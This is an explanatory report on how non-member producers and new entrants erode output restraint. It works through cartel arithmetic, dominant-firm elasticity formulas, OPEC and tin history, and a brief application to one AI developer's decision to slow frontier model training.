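# Outside Producers and New Entrants: How Non-Members Erode Output Restraint

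## Members, outsiders and what restraint is for

Output restraint is an agreement or policy by which producers supply less, or develop more slowly, than they could. Oil-exporting governments practise it today, tin producers did so under a series of treaties between 1956 and 1985, and in 2026 a leading AI developer postponed work on its next model. None of these arrangements has covered every producer, and those outside are free to expand. Their extra output can replace some or all of what the participants hold back.

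In a simple example, ten mines produce the same metal, and each sells 100 tonnes a year at $1,000 a tonne. Six of them agree to cut output by a fifth, to 80 tonnes each, while the other four stay outside the agreement and keep selling 100 tonnes each. The members' 20 per cent cut therefore reduces total supply by only 12 per cent, from 1,000 tonnes to 880.

The six mines are the members, the producers that the restraint binds. The fringe is every producer outside it: the four existing mines and any new entrant, meaning a producer that enters the business after the members make their cut. The term is from a standard model in the economics of competition, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe* sets out in a single diagram. In the model, one large seller chooses its price knowing that its small rivals will sell as much as is profitable for them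 at that price, and it serves only the remaining demand. Despite the name, fringe producers can be large. In oil, the fringe includes the United States, the largest producer in the world.

How far the price rises after the cut depends on how buyers and the fringe respond, and economists measure both responses with elasticities. Demand elasticity is the percentage fall in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent, written as a positive number. If the price of eggs rises by 10 per cent and households buy 2 per cent fewer, because eggs have few substitutes at breakfast, the elasticity is 0.2. The elasticity for strawberries would be much higher, since shoppers can buy cherries instead.

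Fringe supply elasticity is the percentage rise in outside output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If a town's egg farmers restrict their sales and the price rises by 10 per cent, people with a few hens in the garden will start selling eggs they used to eat, raising outside sales by perhaps 3 per cent in the first weeks. The elasticity is then 0.3. After a year, when they have had time to raise more hens, it could be several times as high.

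The calculation for the mines uses a straight-line demand curve and an elasticity of 0.3, within the range of 0.1 to 0.6 that economists have estimated for tin in the short run.

| What the four outsiders do | Total output (tonnes) | Price per tonne | Members' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint by anyone | 1,000 | $1,000 | $600,000 |
| Six cut, outsiders stay at 100 each | 880 | $1,400 | $672,000 |
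| Six cut, outsiders add 10 each | 920 | about $1,270 | about $608,000 |
| Six cut, outsiders add 30 each | 1,000 | $1,000 | $480,000 |

If the outsiders do nothing, the members earn 12 per cent more revenue from a fifth less metal, and they save the cost of mining the other 120 tonnes. If each outsider adds 10 tonnes, which implies a fringe supply elasticity of a little under 0.4, the revenue gain falls to about 1 per cent. One new entrant with a 40-tonne mine would have the same effect. In the limiting case, where outsiders can expand at the old price, each adds 30 tonnes, the price does not rise, and the members lose a fifth of their revenue to their competitors.

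### Broken quotas and outside supply

Those extra 40 tonnes could also come from inside the agreement. If two members each promise to sell 80 tonnes but secretly sell 100, the price falls to the same $1,270. Unlike an outsider, though, these members have broken a promise, so the others can inspect their figures, demand that they make up for the excess, or threaten to abandon their own cuts.

Oil has produced both kinds of failure, sometimes in the same month. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, and its members meet regularly to set production targets. In 2016 OPEC signed an agreement with ten other producing countries, the largest of which was Russia, to form a wider group, OPEC+. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *What is OPEC+ and how is it different from OPEC?* (2023), attributes the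 agreement largely to a fall in prices caused by growing American shale output. OPEC+ now has 21 countries, seven of which set monthly targets, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026).

In the early 1980s demand for oil was falling, and OPEC limited its members to a combined 17.5 million barrels a day. The economist Douglas Bohi, writing in the magazine Resources soon afterwards, found members discounting their prices and exceeding their quotas, and was surprised that they did not cheat more. In October 1984 Norway, a non-member, cut its official price. Britain, also a non-member, and Nigeria, a member, followed. OPEC responded by temporarily lowering its quotas to 16 million barrels a day, and met again in December to consider stricter policing of its members. Such policing might have restrained Nigeria, but it could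 not restrain Norway or Britain, which had broken no agreement.

Output that would break a member's quota breaks no rule once the producer leaves. The United Arab Emirates had complained for years that its quotas were too low, according to AP's *United Arab Emirates says it will leave OPEC* (2026), and on 1 May 2026 it left both OPEC and OPEC+. In September it pumped 3.917 million barrels a day, about 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed had it stayed, according to OPEC figures cited by Reuters. EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026) adds that Abu Dhabi's national oil company disputed the account without supplying its own numbers. If the figures are right, a member producing that much would have been cheating, and the other members could have demanded compensating cuts. Some OPEC+ members now have to make such cuts, according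 to Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026), but the Emirates does not because it has left.

The Emirates' departure also shows how much the group's share of output depends on its membership. OPEC+ produced about 46 per cent of the world's crude oil in 2025. Without the Emirates the figure is about 42 per cent, according to the EIA estimates in The Tribune's *OPEC's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Non-members therefore produce more crude than members.

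A fringe of that size may not respond quickly. War in the Middle East has shut in a good deal of members' oil in 2026, and Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026) reports EIA forecasts that OPEC+ output will fall by 3.25 million barrels a day over the year. Producers outside the group, including American ones, are forecast to add about 0.34 million, roughly a tenth of the loss. The comparison is rough because nobody chose this cut and the war also interrupted Emirati production. Still, Brent crude, the international benchmark, was near $118 a barrel at the end of October, which gave outsiders a strong reason to pump more.

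Cheating by members and outside supply can reinforce each other. Bohi linked the discounting of 1984 to members' budget troubles, which growing production outside OPEC had helped to cause. Policing and bargaining among members are a separate problem with their own remedies, so this report discusses cheating only where outside producers help to provoke it.

### Tin and artificial intelligence

Restraint in tin rested on a treaty between governments. *Operation Of The International Tin Agreement* (Witzig, 1981), a study for the US Bureau of Mines, covers five successive five-year agreements from 1956 and identifies their two main tools: a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin to hold the price up and sold it to hold the price down, and export controls, which capped how much tin the producing countries could ship. Consuming countries also signed, including the United States from 1976 (The Northern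 Miner, *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*), but only the producing countries were members with output to hold back.

The sixth International Tin Agreement was in force when the International Tin Council, which ran the system, announced on 24 October 1985 that it could not pay its debts. It defaulted on almost £900 million. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that such an agreement lasts only if its prices are realistic and its members account for most of the world's output.

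In artificial intelligence, restraint usually applies to the work of frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at a given date. This work is harder to count than barrels or tonnes. A pause stops some or all of it. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects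 continue meanwhile and will make up some of the lost time, so the company as a whole has slowed but not stopped.

Anthropic adopted the delay alone, so that restraint has one member, and every other laboratory belongs to the fringe. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but their proposal does not yet bind anyone.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and a laboratory without enough of it cannot build a frontier model. Outsiders can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Downloading one gives them its trained parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They do not pay for the compute used to train it and need only enough compute to run or adapt it.

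### Price, total or absence

Whether a fringe of a given size matters depends on the members' goal. Some want a higher price than the market would otherwise reach. OPEC describes its mission more mildly, as stabilising the market and securing "a steady income to producers", as quoted in Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025*. The tin treaties set a ceiling price as well as a floor. But both OPEC and the tin producers held back supply to support a price, and even modest growth in outside supply undermines that. In the example of the mines, outsiders who replaced a third of the cut took away nearly all of the members' extra revenue.

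Other restraint is meant to reduce total output. Governments that limit a cod catch want more cod left in the sea, whatever happens to the price of fish. By this measure the mining agreement was still useful after outsiders added 40 tonnes, because the members had cut 120 and total output fell by 80. But somebody has to accept the lost income, and members who counted on a higher price to make up for it may give up long before outsiders have offset the whole cut.

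Pacing in AI resembles a catch limit, but catches add up across boats, whereas the capability of the most advanced model depends on whichever developer is in front. A laboratory two years behind the leader does not advance that frontier for now, however fast it grows. A laboratory one month behind that keeps working at the leader's usual speed catches up before a six-week delay ends. Some of what Anthropic hopes to gain does not depend on its rivals. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their parameters harder to steal, and that protection holds whether or not other developers wait.

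A restraint can also aim to prevent something entirely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that can exceed human capabilities. Casar responded to Amodei, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). By that standard, a restraint that only delays a dangerous system by six weeks has failed. The six mines' restraint would also have failed before any outsider expanded, because the other four went on selling 400 tonnes.

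Amodei rejects a stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This argument about outsiders weighs most heavily against a ban, because an American statute binds only developers within reach of American law, and a single capable developer beyond it could still build what the statute forbids.

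## How outside supply weakens the members' hold on price

When members raise the price, they lose sales because buyers use less and outsiders produce more. Residual demand is the amount buyers still want from the members at each price after outsiders have sold their output. The faster it shrinks as the price rises, the less the members can charge above their costs.

Suppose the six member mines raise the price by 1 per cent, from $1,000 a tonne to $1,010. If demand elasticity is 0.3, buyers take 0.3 per cent less metal, or 3 tonnes out of 1,000. If the fringe supply elasticity is 0.37, the four outsiders sell 0.37 per cent more, or about 1.5 tonnes on top of their 400. The members lose both amounts, about 4.5 tonnes, which is 0.75 per cent of the 600 tonnes they sold before. The elasticity of demand for their metal is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.3 for the metal as a whole.

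Leakage is the share of the members' cut that outsiders' extra output replaces. Here it is 1.5 tonnes out of 4.5, or one third, the same as when the members withheld 120 tonnes and the outsiders added 40.

### The formulas

Let s be the members' share of total output, d the demand elasticity and f the fringe supply elasticity. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by d per cent of the total. The fringe has a share of 1 − s and expands by f per cent, which adds (1 − s)f per cent of the total. The members lose the sum of the two. Since they sell only a share s of the total, dividing by s turns that sum into a percentage of their own sales:

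elasticity of residual demand = (d + (1 − s)f) / s

leakage = (1 − s)f / (d + (1 − s)f)

Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, derive the first formula with calculus for a single large firm, and the same reasoning covers a group that acts as one. They point out that a small share hurts the seller in two ways. Its rivals are larger, so the same percentage response from them takes away more sales, and it collects a smaller part of the extra profit that its own output cut creates for the industry. When the seller has the entire market, s = 1 and the formula reduces to d. As the share approaches zero, the elasticity grows without limit, and the seller has to accept the market price.

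The elasticity also determines the most profitable price. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and the markup is the gap between price and marginal cost. If the elasticity of residual demand is e, a further price rise of 1 per cent brings in about 1 per cent more revenue on the units the members still sell, and they lose the markup on the e per cent of sales that disappear. The members should keep raising the price until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

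markup / price = 1 / e

With a demand elasticity of 4, the most profitable markup is a quarter of the price, so a product that costs $75 to make sells for $100.

For an elasticity below 1, the formula gives a markup larger than the price, which is impossible when production costs anything. Members facing such an elasticity can still gain by raising the price. If a 10 per cent rise loses them 5 per cent of their sales, their revenue goes up and they have less to produce. The elasticity normally increases with the price until further rises no longer benefit them. Along the straight-line demand curve in the mining example, buyers become more sensitive at higher prices. The outsiders' response takes away most of the remaining gain, so a price rise of 27 per cent increased the members' revenue by only about 1 per cent.

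In another version of the model, outsiders will supply any amount at some fixed price, perhaps because newcomers can enter freely at that price. The members then cannot charge more than that, whatever their market share.

### Year one and year ten

A cartel, a group of producers that agrees to limit output or fix prices, can face very different elasticities at different times. The two cases below use round numbers for illustration.

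| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Members' share of output (s) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Demand elasticity (d) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fringe supply elasticity (f) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity of residual demand | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Leakage | 33% | 41% |
| Best markup, as a share of price | none: a higher price still pays | about 35% |
| Members' revenue after a 10% price rise | up about 7% | down about 21% |

In the first year after oil prices rise, most drivers keep the same car and most outside producers have only the wells they had already drilled. Ten years later, drivers have bought smaller cars, power stations have switched to other fuels, and outside producers have opened new fields.

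If a barrel costs the members $10 to produce and they have pushed the price up to $50, raising the price another 10 per cent in year one would increase their profit by about 9 per cent. In year ten the same rise would reduce profit by about 19 per cent, while a 10 per cent price cut would increase it by about 12 per cent. If the elasticity of 2.8 held at every price, their most profitable price would be about $15.50. Someone looking only at year one would therefore think the group could charge almost anything, though its product would be overpriced by year ten.

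Most of that change has little to do with leakage. If the elasticities of demand and outside supply both rose fivefold while the members kept half the market, leakage would stay at one third, because buyers and outsiders would become more responsive in the same proportion, but the elasticity of residual demand would rise from 0.3 to 1.5. The fall in the members' share from 0.5 to 0.3 accounts for the rest of the increase and all of the rise in leakage. Even in the long run, 59 of every 100 barrels that the members withhold stay off the market, so the members have more trouble raising the price than reducing total output.

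Kaplow and Shapiro note that a seller's market share depends on the price it chooses. Members who hold the price high for ten years finance the outside expansion that reduces their share, so the long-run column is partly a result of their own earlier pricing. A government that needs money for this year's budget may still keep the price high, because the extra revenue arrives before the customers leave.

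### Estimates for OPEC

*OPEC's market power* (Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma, 2018) fitted this model to quarterly oil data from 1986 to 2016, with OPEC as the dominant seller and all other producers as the fringe. It found that OPEC exercised market power over the period. A 2015 working paper by the same authors, with the same title and data up to 2009, gives the method and estimates in detail. OPEC's share in those years rose from 30 per cent in 1986 to 40 per cent in 1992 and then stayed close to that level, so the fringe supplied more than OPEC throughout.

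Oil demand and supply both shift from quarter to quarter, so a chart of prices against quantities shows neither elasticity. The working paper therefore estimates three equations together. The first relates world demand to the oil price and world GDP. The second relates non-OPEC output to the price and to the cost of producing oil outside OPEC. The third sets the price as a markup over OPEC's marginal cost, using the markup formula above. Because world GDP directly shifts only demand and production costs directly shift only supply, the model can separate demand from supply by tracking how prices and quantities respond to each.

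The estimated long-run elasticity is 0.34 for demand and 0.31 for non-OPEC supply. With OPEC's share at 40 per cent, those figures give an elasticity of residual demand of about 1.3 and leakage of about 35 per cent. The study's market-power index, which is one minus the leakage, is 0.65 on a scale from 0 (perfect competition) to 1 (monopoly).

The average markup was 76 per cent of the price, so a barrel selling for $50 would have had a marginal cost of about $12. The markup rose from 51 per cent in 1986 to 82 per cent in 1998. The model holds both elasticities constant, so the entire increase comes from OPEC's growing market share.

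The average markup of 76 per cent is more than twice the 35 per cent in the long-run column, because the estimated elasticities are lower than 0.5 and OPEC's share was above 0.3 for most of the period. The fringe did limit OPEC, since with the same demand elasticity and no outside supply, OPEC would have faced an elasticity of 0.34, low enough to make a further price rise profitable. But a fringe that supplies 60 per cent of output and expands by only 0.31 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price still leaves OPEC a large markup.

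The index of 0.65 follows arithmetically from the two elasticities and OPEC's share, so it measures how much power a united OPEC would have had, whether or not the members ever agreed on anything. The evidence that they used this power comes from comparing two models. When Golombek and colleagues assumed that OPEC accepted the market price, the estimated demand elasticity was 0.01 with the wrong sign, as though buyers ignored price. When they included a markup, the estimate became plausible and precise. A formal test did not reject the dominant-firm model in favour of the price-taking one, but this does not show that price-taking is false, and the demand estimate depends on accepting the markup.

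The estimates also depend on the data and the specification. In a 2013 draft, Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma put the elasticity of demand at 0.39 and that of non-OPEC supply at 0.25. When they replaced the crude price in the 2015 paper with what consumers in rich countries pay for oil products, the figures became 0.45 and 0.18, and leakage fell to 19 per cent. When they split the period in two, the demand elasticity was similar in each half, but the income elasticity of oil use was 0.27 in 1986–1997 and 3.32 in 1998–2009. They suggest that the second figure reflects rapid growth in China and India, and that the model may be too simple to capture OPEC's behaviour. These results reasonably support leakage of between a fifth and a little over a third, but the exact markup is much less certain.

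Growth in the world economy also raised prices, whatever OPEC did. In the 2015 model, the oil price in 2009 is about 150 per cent above its 1997 level, but only about 50 per cent above it if world GDP is held at its 1997 level. A rising price is therefore poor evidence that output restraint is working, and members who attribute the rise to their own restraint may be surprised when demand weakens.

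### When the oil can run out

The formulas so far treat each year separately. Unlike eggs or cars, oil comes from a fixed stock, so each barrel sold this year leaves one fewer to sell later. Salant (1976), in *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure*, accounted for this in a model of the world oil market, treating the cartel as a single enterprise that dominates the other producers because it has larger reserves. He looked for paths of prices and sales over time that neither the cartel nor the other producers would want to depart from. Under simplified assumptions about costs, he found that non-members receive a disproportionate share of the extra profit the cartel creates, and that the cartel's restriction eventually leaves it as the only supplier.

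Anyone who owns oil can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave it in the ground. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a barrel worth $50 now has to fetch at least $52.50 next year to make waiting worthwhile. While outsiders still have oil to sell, the price has to rise at about the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, they would all sell at once.

Because the cartel is large, each extra barrel it sells this year lowers the price of all its other barrels. It therefore spreads out its sales and keeps more oil for later. Once the outsiders have sold all their oil, the price no longer has to rise at the rate of interest, and under common assumptions about demand it rises more slowly. Outsiders have no reason to hold oil into that period, so they sell first.

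Suppose the price starts at $50 and rises by 5 per cent a year for ten years, while the outsiders are still selling, and by 3 per cent a year after that. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, an outsider's barrel is worth $50 today whichever of the first ten years it is sold in. A barrel that the cartel holds back until year twenty sells for about $109, which is worth only about $41 today. Both groups benefit from the higher price, but the outsiders get it on every barrel without having to delay sales as the members do. Members can easily come to envy the outsiders, which is one reason producers leave the cartel.

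Salant's model predicts that outside producers will eventually run out of oil, which would end the members' problem with them. Half a century later, producers outside OPEC still pump more than half of the world's crude. The model assumes that outsiders have a fixed stock, but they have kept finding more. Golombek and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that world reserves had changed little over about thirty years, because new discoveries had made up for extraction, and that attempts to explain long-run prices by scarcity had had limited success. Salant's conclusion that outsiders gain most does not depend on their running out, because they do well as long as they can sell freely at a price that others support.

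The timing of responses was also missing. Salant (1982), in *Imperfect competition in the international energy market*, described a computerised version of the approach in which users could specify costs, demand, reserves and coalition membership. He listed two shortcomings. Each player had to choose its whole output schedule in advance, and the model could not handle lags. Without lags, buyers and outsiders respond fully at once, so the model misses the difference between their responses in year one and year ten.

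Pindyck (1976), in *Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources*, built small models of the oil, copper and bauxite markets that included both depletion and slow adjustment. He worked out the most profitable price path with and without a cartel and compared total profits, discounting later ones. Forming a cartel produced gains in oil and bauxite but not in copper. The deciding factors seemed to be the smaller market share of the copper exporters' council and the lags in adjustment, rather than depletion. The simple formulas represent these factors with s and the growth of d and f over time, so for many purposes the simple model includes most of what matters.

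### Whether OPEC acts as one seller

The model assumes a fringe that takes the price as given and members who act as one. Neither assumption fits oil well.

Kaplow and Shapiro's version takes the supply response of the other firms and potential entrants as given, and they say it does not explain how these firms behave. Hundreds of small drilling companies may respond that way, but a government with large fields can see that its own output affects the price. *Cooperate or Compete*, a study from KAPSARC, a research centre in Riyadh, describes how Russia now cooperates with OPEC to stabilise prices. Golombek and colleagues count Russia in the fringe throughout, which was a fair description until 2016. When a large outsider starts to restrict output, the members' effective share rises. In the long-run case, if producers with 15 per cent of world output joined the members, the elasticity of residual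 demand would fall from 2.8 to about 1.7 and the best markup would rise from 35 to about 58 per cent of the price.

Outside producers deciding whether to drill also consider the price over the life of the well, which the 2015 paper acknowledges its model leaves out. For example, if OPEC builds more production capacity, non-members may expect higher OPEC output and change their own plans, and OPEC may then respond to those changes.

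The assumption that members act together is more disputed, and the literature Golombek and colleagues review has not settled the question. Griffin (1985) concluded that most OPEC countries acted as members of a cartel. Spilimbergo (2001) found no support for the idea that the members, apart from Saudi Arabia, shared out the market between 1983 and 1991. Smith (2005) placed OPEC somewhere between a cartel and a group of large producers acting independently. There are also historical reasons for doubt. Some Arab countries brought about the 1973 price rise, while Iraq and Iran stayed out of the embargo. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates raised output to replace the lost oil, so the higher price did not last.

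One response is to make the dominant group smaller. The 2015 paper includes a version in which only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates restrain output together and every other OPEC country belongs to the fringe. The market-power index falls from 0.65 to 0.31, which means leakage of 69 per cent. The estimated demand elasticity also falls, from 0.34 to 0.10. The buyers are the same in both versions, so at least one of the elasticity estimates must be wrong, and the gap between them shows how much the results depend on which countries the researcher assumes are acting together.

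In *Saudi Aramco and the oil market*, Nakov and Nuño Barrau treat the Saudi state oil company as the only dominant producer. They show that a dominant firm can exist if its costs are lower than those of the competitive fringe. But low costs give it little control over price. If the long-run elasticities of demand and fringe supply are both 0.5, a producer with a tenth of the market faces a residual demand elasticity of 9.5 and can sustain a markup of only about 11 per cent of the price.

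Better evidence that somebody in OPEC restrains output comes from a method that does not rely on estimates of how buyers respond. In a competitive market, the cheapest oil should be produced first. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses detailed data on world oil production from 1970 to 2014 to measure the waste caused by departures from that order, holding total output fixed. It attributes between 14.1 and 21.9 per cent of this waste, or $105 billion to $163 billion, to OPEC's market power. This is another form of the cost of leakage, because expensive outside barrels replace cheap ones that members leave in the ground. But a large producer that held back on its own would leave much the same pattern, so the finding supports market power without showing that the members exercise it together.

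The model also assumes that the members know their own residual demand. *Clumsy cartel*, an article written when oil demand was falling and OPEC was cutting output in response, accepts that OPEC was a cartel but argues that it had tightened the market too much and that its statistics were too crude for reliable production decisions. Members who judge the elasticity from the first year's sales are likely to cut output too much, because those sales understate the long-run elasticity.

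The critics' strongest point is that if only a few Gulf producers hold back output, most of OPEC belongs in the fringe, whatever quotas its governments have signed. The outside share of supply would then be much larger than the non-OPEC share, and leakage may be closer to 69 per cent than to 35.

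## Slow entry: non-OPEC oil after the price shocks of the 1970s

The price of crude oil rose sharply twice in the 1970s. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States, and by 1974 oil cost more than three times as much as before, after allowing for inflation. The price doubled again in 1979 and 1980, following the revolution in Iran, and was by then more than five times its 1970 level (Gately, 1986, *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*). Higher prices gave producers outside OPEC a strong incentive to expand, but their combined output, excluding the Soviet Union and China, fell for the first three years after the 1973 shock.

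The entry lag, the time between the incentive to enter and the first outside output, can be short for a company that already has a producing field. In *Oil Resource Wealth of the Middle East* (1992), the economist Morris Adelman denied that long lead times are typical of the oil industry. He argued that companies add most of their new reserves in fields they are already working, and that a well takes two weeks to drill in the United States and two months in the Middle East. He had seen Saudi Arabia raise its capacity from seven to nine million barrels a day in several months.

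Most of the outside oil of the late 1970s was slow to reach the market. Much of it lay under the North Sea or on the Arctic coast of Alaska, where companies had to build platforms and pipelines before they could sell any oil. Shale drilling shortened this lag only much later.

### From discovery to first oil

Companies had found oil in the North Sea before the first shock. They discovered Norway's Ekofisk field in 1969, and BP found the large Forties field, off Scotland, in 1970. BP had already committed to developing Forties when the embargo began, and it produced the first oil there in 1975, five years after the discovery but only two after the embargo.

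Britain's oil output was 12,000 barrels a day in 1975, 245,000 in 1976 and 1.57 million in 1979, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004). It levelled off at about 2.5 million between 1984 and 1986, a decade after the first oil. Norway's output grew more slowly, from 32,000 barrels a day in 1973 to 403,000 in 1979 and 788,000 in 1985. It did not peak until 2000, at 3.2 million.

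Companies discovered Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, but getting the oil to market required an 800-mile pipeline to an ice-free port, and disputes over land and the environment delayed it for years. Congress authorised the pipeline in November 1973, a month after the embargo began, and it opened in 1977. Alaska produced 173,000 barrels a day in 1976, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. By 1985 it was producing about 1.8 million, judging by Gately's estimate that American output without Alaska would have been 25 per cent lower that year than in 1970. Prudhoe Bay's output began to decline in 1988, according to Borg's *Non-OPEC Oil Production* (1990).

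Even with a pipeline already in place, a new field could take years to develop. Companies found the smaller Endicott field, off the coast near Prudhoe Bay, in 1978. They spent $1.1 billion developing it, and it was scheduled to reach 100,000 barrels a day in 1988.

Mexico was the exception to the pattern of old discoveries. Gately notes that it had the only substantial finds outside OPEC after 1973. The first of its new southern fields was discovered in 1972, but the giant offshore field Cantarell was discovered in 1976 and started producing three years later. Mexican output rose from 465,000 barrels a day in 1973 to 831,000 in 1976 and 2.75 million in 1982, and reached its 1980s peak of 2.78 million in 1984.

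Outside the Soviet Union and China, non-OPEC producers pumped 15.6 million barrels a day in 1973, 15.3 million in 1976, 18.6 million in 1979 and 23.7 million in 1985. Gately also dates the substantial increases from 1977. Forecasters first expected non-OPEC supply to respond too quickly, then underestimated it. Milton Friedman wrote in March 1974 that the Arab producers could not keep the price at $10 for long even if they cut their output to zero, and most analysts in the next year or so also expected buyers and non-OPEC producers to adjust faster than they did. By 1976–78, little extra non-OPEC oil had appeared, and most observers had decided that the higher price would last. In 1980 and 1981 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University compared ten models of the oil market, and nine projected too little of the coming non-OPEC supply.

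### Soviet and Chinese oil

The largest non-OPEC gains in the years after the embargo came from the Soviet Union and China, planned economies whose oil industries were not guided by the world price. Between 1973 and 1979, Soviet output rose from 8.3 to 11.4 million barrels a day and Chinese output from 1.1 to 2.1 million. The two countries accounted for 58 per cent of non-OPEC growth. After the price doubled again, the Soviet Union added only 0.2 million barrels a day over the following six years and China 0.4 million, together about a tenth of non-OPEC growth.

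Their oil still matters to OPEC, because a country that meets its own needs does not buy anyone else's. Borg includes both in the non-OPEC group for this reason and adds that Soviet exports became an important source of hard currency. They took sales from OPEC through the surplus they exported and the imports they avoided. Soviet oil consumption kept growing after 1973, so the effect on OPEC was smaller than the rise in Soviet output.

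Growth in Soviet and Chinese oil output reduced the residual demand for OPEC's oil, but little of this growth was leakage, because OPEC would have faced most of the competition at any price.

### What OPEC lost, and to whom

The table gives crude oil output in millions of barrels a day. OPEC's output comes from the companion page of the same Energy Information Administration review. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

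| | 1973 | 1979 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mexico | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| United States | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Soviet Union | 8.3 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| China | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Other non-OPEC | 5.9 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| All non-OPEC | 25.1 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| OPEC | 30.6 | 30.6 | 16.2 |
| World | 55.7 | 62.7 | 54.0 |
| OPEC's share | 55% | 49% | 30% |

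John Kemp of Reuters gives slightly lower shares, 52 per cent in 1973 and 28 per cent in 1985. Most of the difference probably comes from which countries are counted as members. The 2004 review applies its own year's membership to the past, so it leaves out Ecuador and Gabon, which belonged to OPEC in 1985 and later withdrew. Including them would raise the 1985 share by about one point. The 2012 edition of the *Monthly Energy Review* counts Angola and Ecuador but not Indonesia, and its figures give shares of 53 and 28 per cent. The 2016 edition also counts Indonesia, which raises the shares to 56 and 31 per cent. All three versions show a drop of about 25 points, close enough to Kemp's 24 to support his account.

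The changes in output, again in millions of barrels a day, show how much OPEC lost to outsiders and how much to buyers who used less oil, which the share alone does not show.

| | World | Non-OPEC | OPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | +7.0 | +7.0 | 0.0 |
| 1979–82 | −9.2 | +2.6 | −11.8 |
| 1982–85 | +0.5 | +3.1 | −2.6 |
| 1979–85 | −8.7 | +5.7 | −14.4 |
| 1973–85 | −1.7 | +12.8 | −14.4 |

Between 1979 and 1985 OPEC lost 14.4 million barrels a day. Lower world output accounts for about 60 per cent of that and higher non-OPEC supply for about 40 per cent. Mabro (1986), in *The impact of oil prices on demand, supplies and the petroleum industry*, called the combination a "double squeeze". World output stands in for consumption here and exaggerates its fall. Gately estimates that buyers were putting one to two million barrels a day into storage in 1979 and 1980, so part of OPEC's later loss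 was demand for oil to put into storage.

Falling world output explains nearly four fifths of OPEC's loss up to 1982. After that, world output recovered a little while outside producers added another 3.1 million barrels a day, so outside supply explains all of the later loss. If the comparison starts in 1973 instead of 1979, outside supply explains almost nine tenths of the total loss, because consumption rose for six years before it fell. Outside producers supplied all of the growth in those six years, but OPEC had little cause for alarm because its output was steady and its price was much higher.

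OPEC's price was only partly responsible for the fall in consumption. Gately attributes the decline of 1979–82 to the recession, to delayed responses to both price shocks, and to the end of American price controls, which had kept oil cheaper for American buyers than for others. He estimates the price elasticity of oil demand at 0.05 within a year and 0.37 in the long run for the United States, and at 0.18 and 0.72 for France. Power stations accounted for some of this slow adjustment. According to Kemp, oil's share of American electricity generation fell from 17 per cent in 1973 to 4 per cent in 1985, after utilities had built coal and nuclear plants. Those plants would have remained even if the oil price had fallen.

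### Would the oil have come at the old price?

Non-OPEC output rose after the price did, but that does not show that the higher price caused the increase. Adelman (1992), in *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981*, accepted that output had increased in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea, "but not because of the price rise". He had made a similar argument in his published comment on Gately's paper. During the 1970s many governments outside OPEC expected oil to keep gaining value. Some withheld it for later, some overtaxed it, and others demanded terms that foreign companies could not accept. He thought a higher price therefore tended to reduce investment in many areas. When the price fell after 1981, many governments changed course and output rose.

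Gately attributed the same rise to momentum. High prices in the 1970s had led oil companies to start exploring and building, and by the early 1980s they had spent too much to stop. A company that has paid for a platform will keep pumping as long as the price covers its running costs. Borg also held that high prices sped up the development of earlier discoveries, including some that had been uneconomic. In *OPEC's fading market power*, an article for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Ole Kvadsheim makes the same point about fields that would not have been viable at lower prices.

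The 1977 date fits both accounts. Companies that had found fields around 1970 would have been ready to produce by then whatever the price. Companies that reacted to the 1973 shock would also have needed until about then to start producing.

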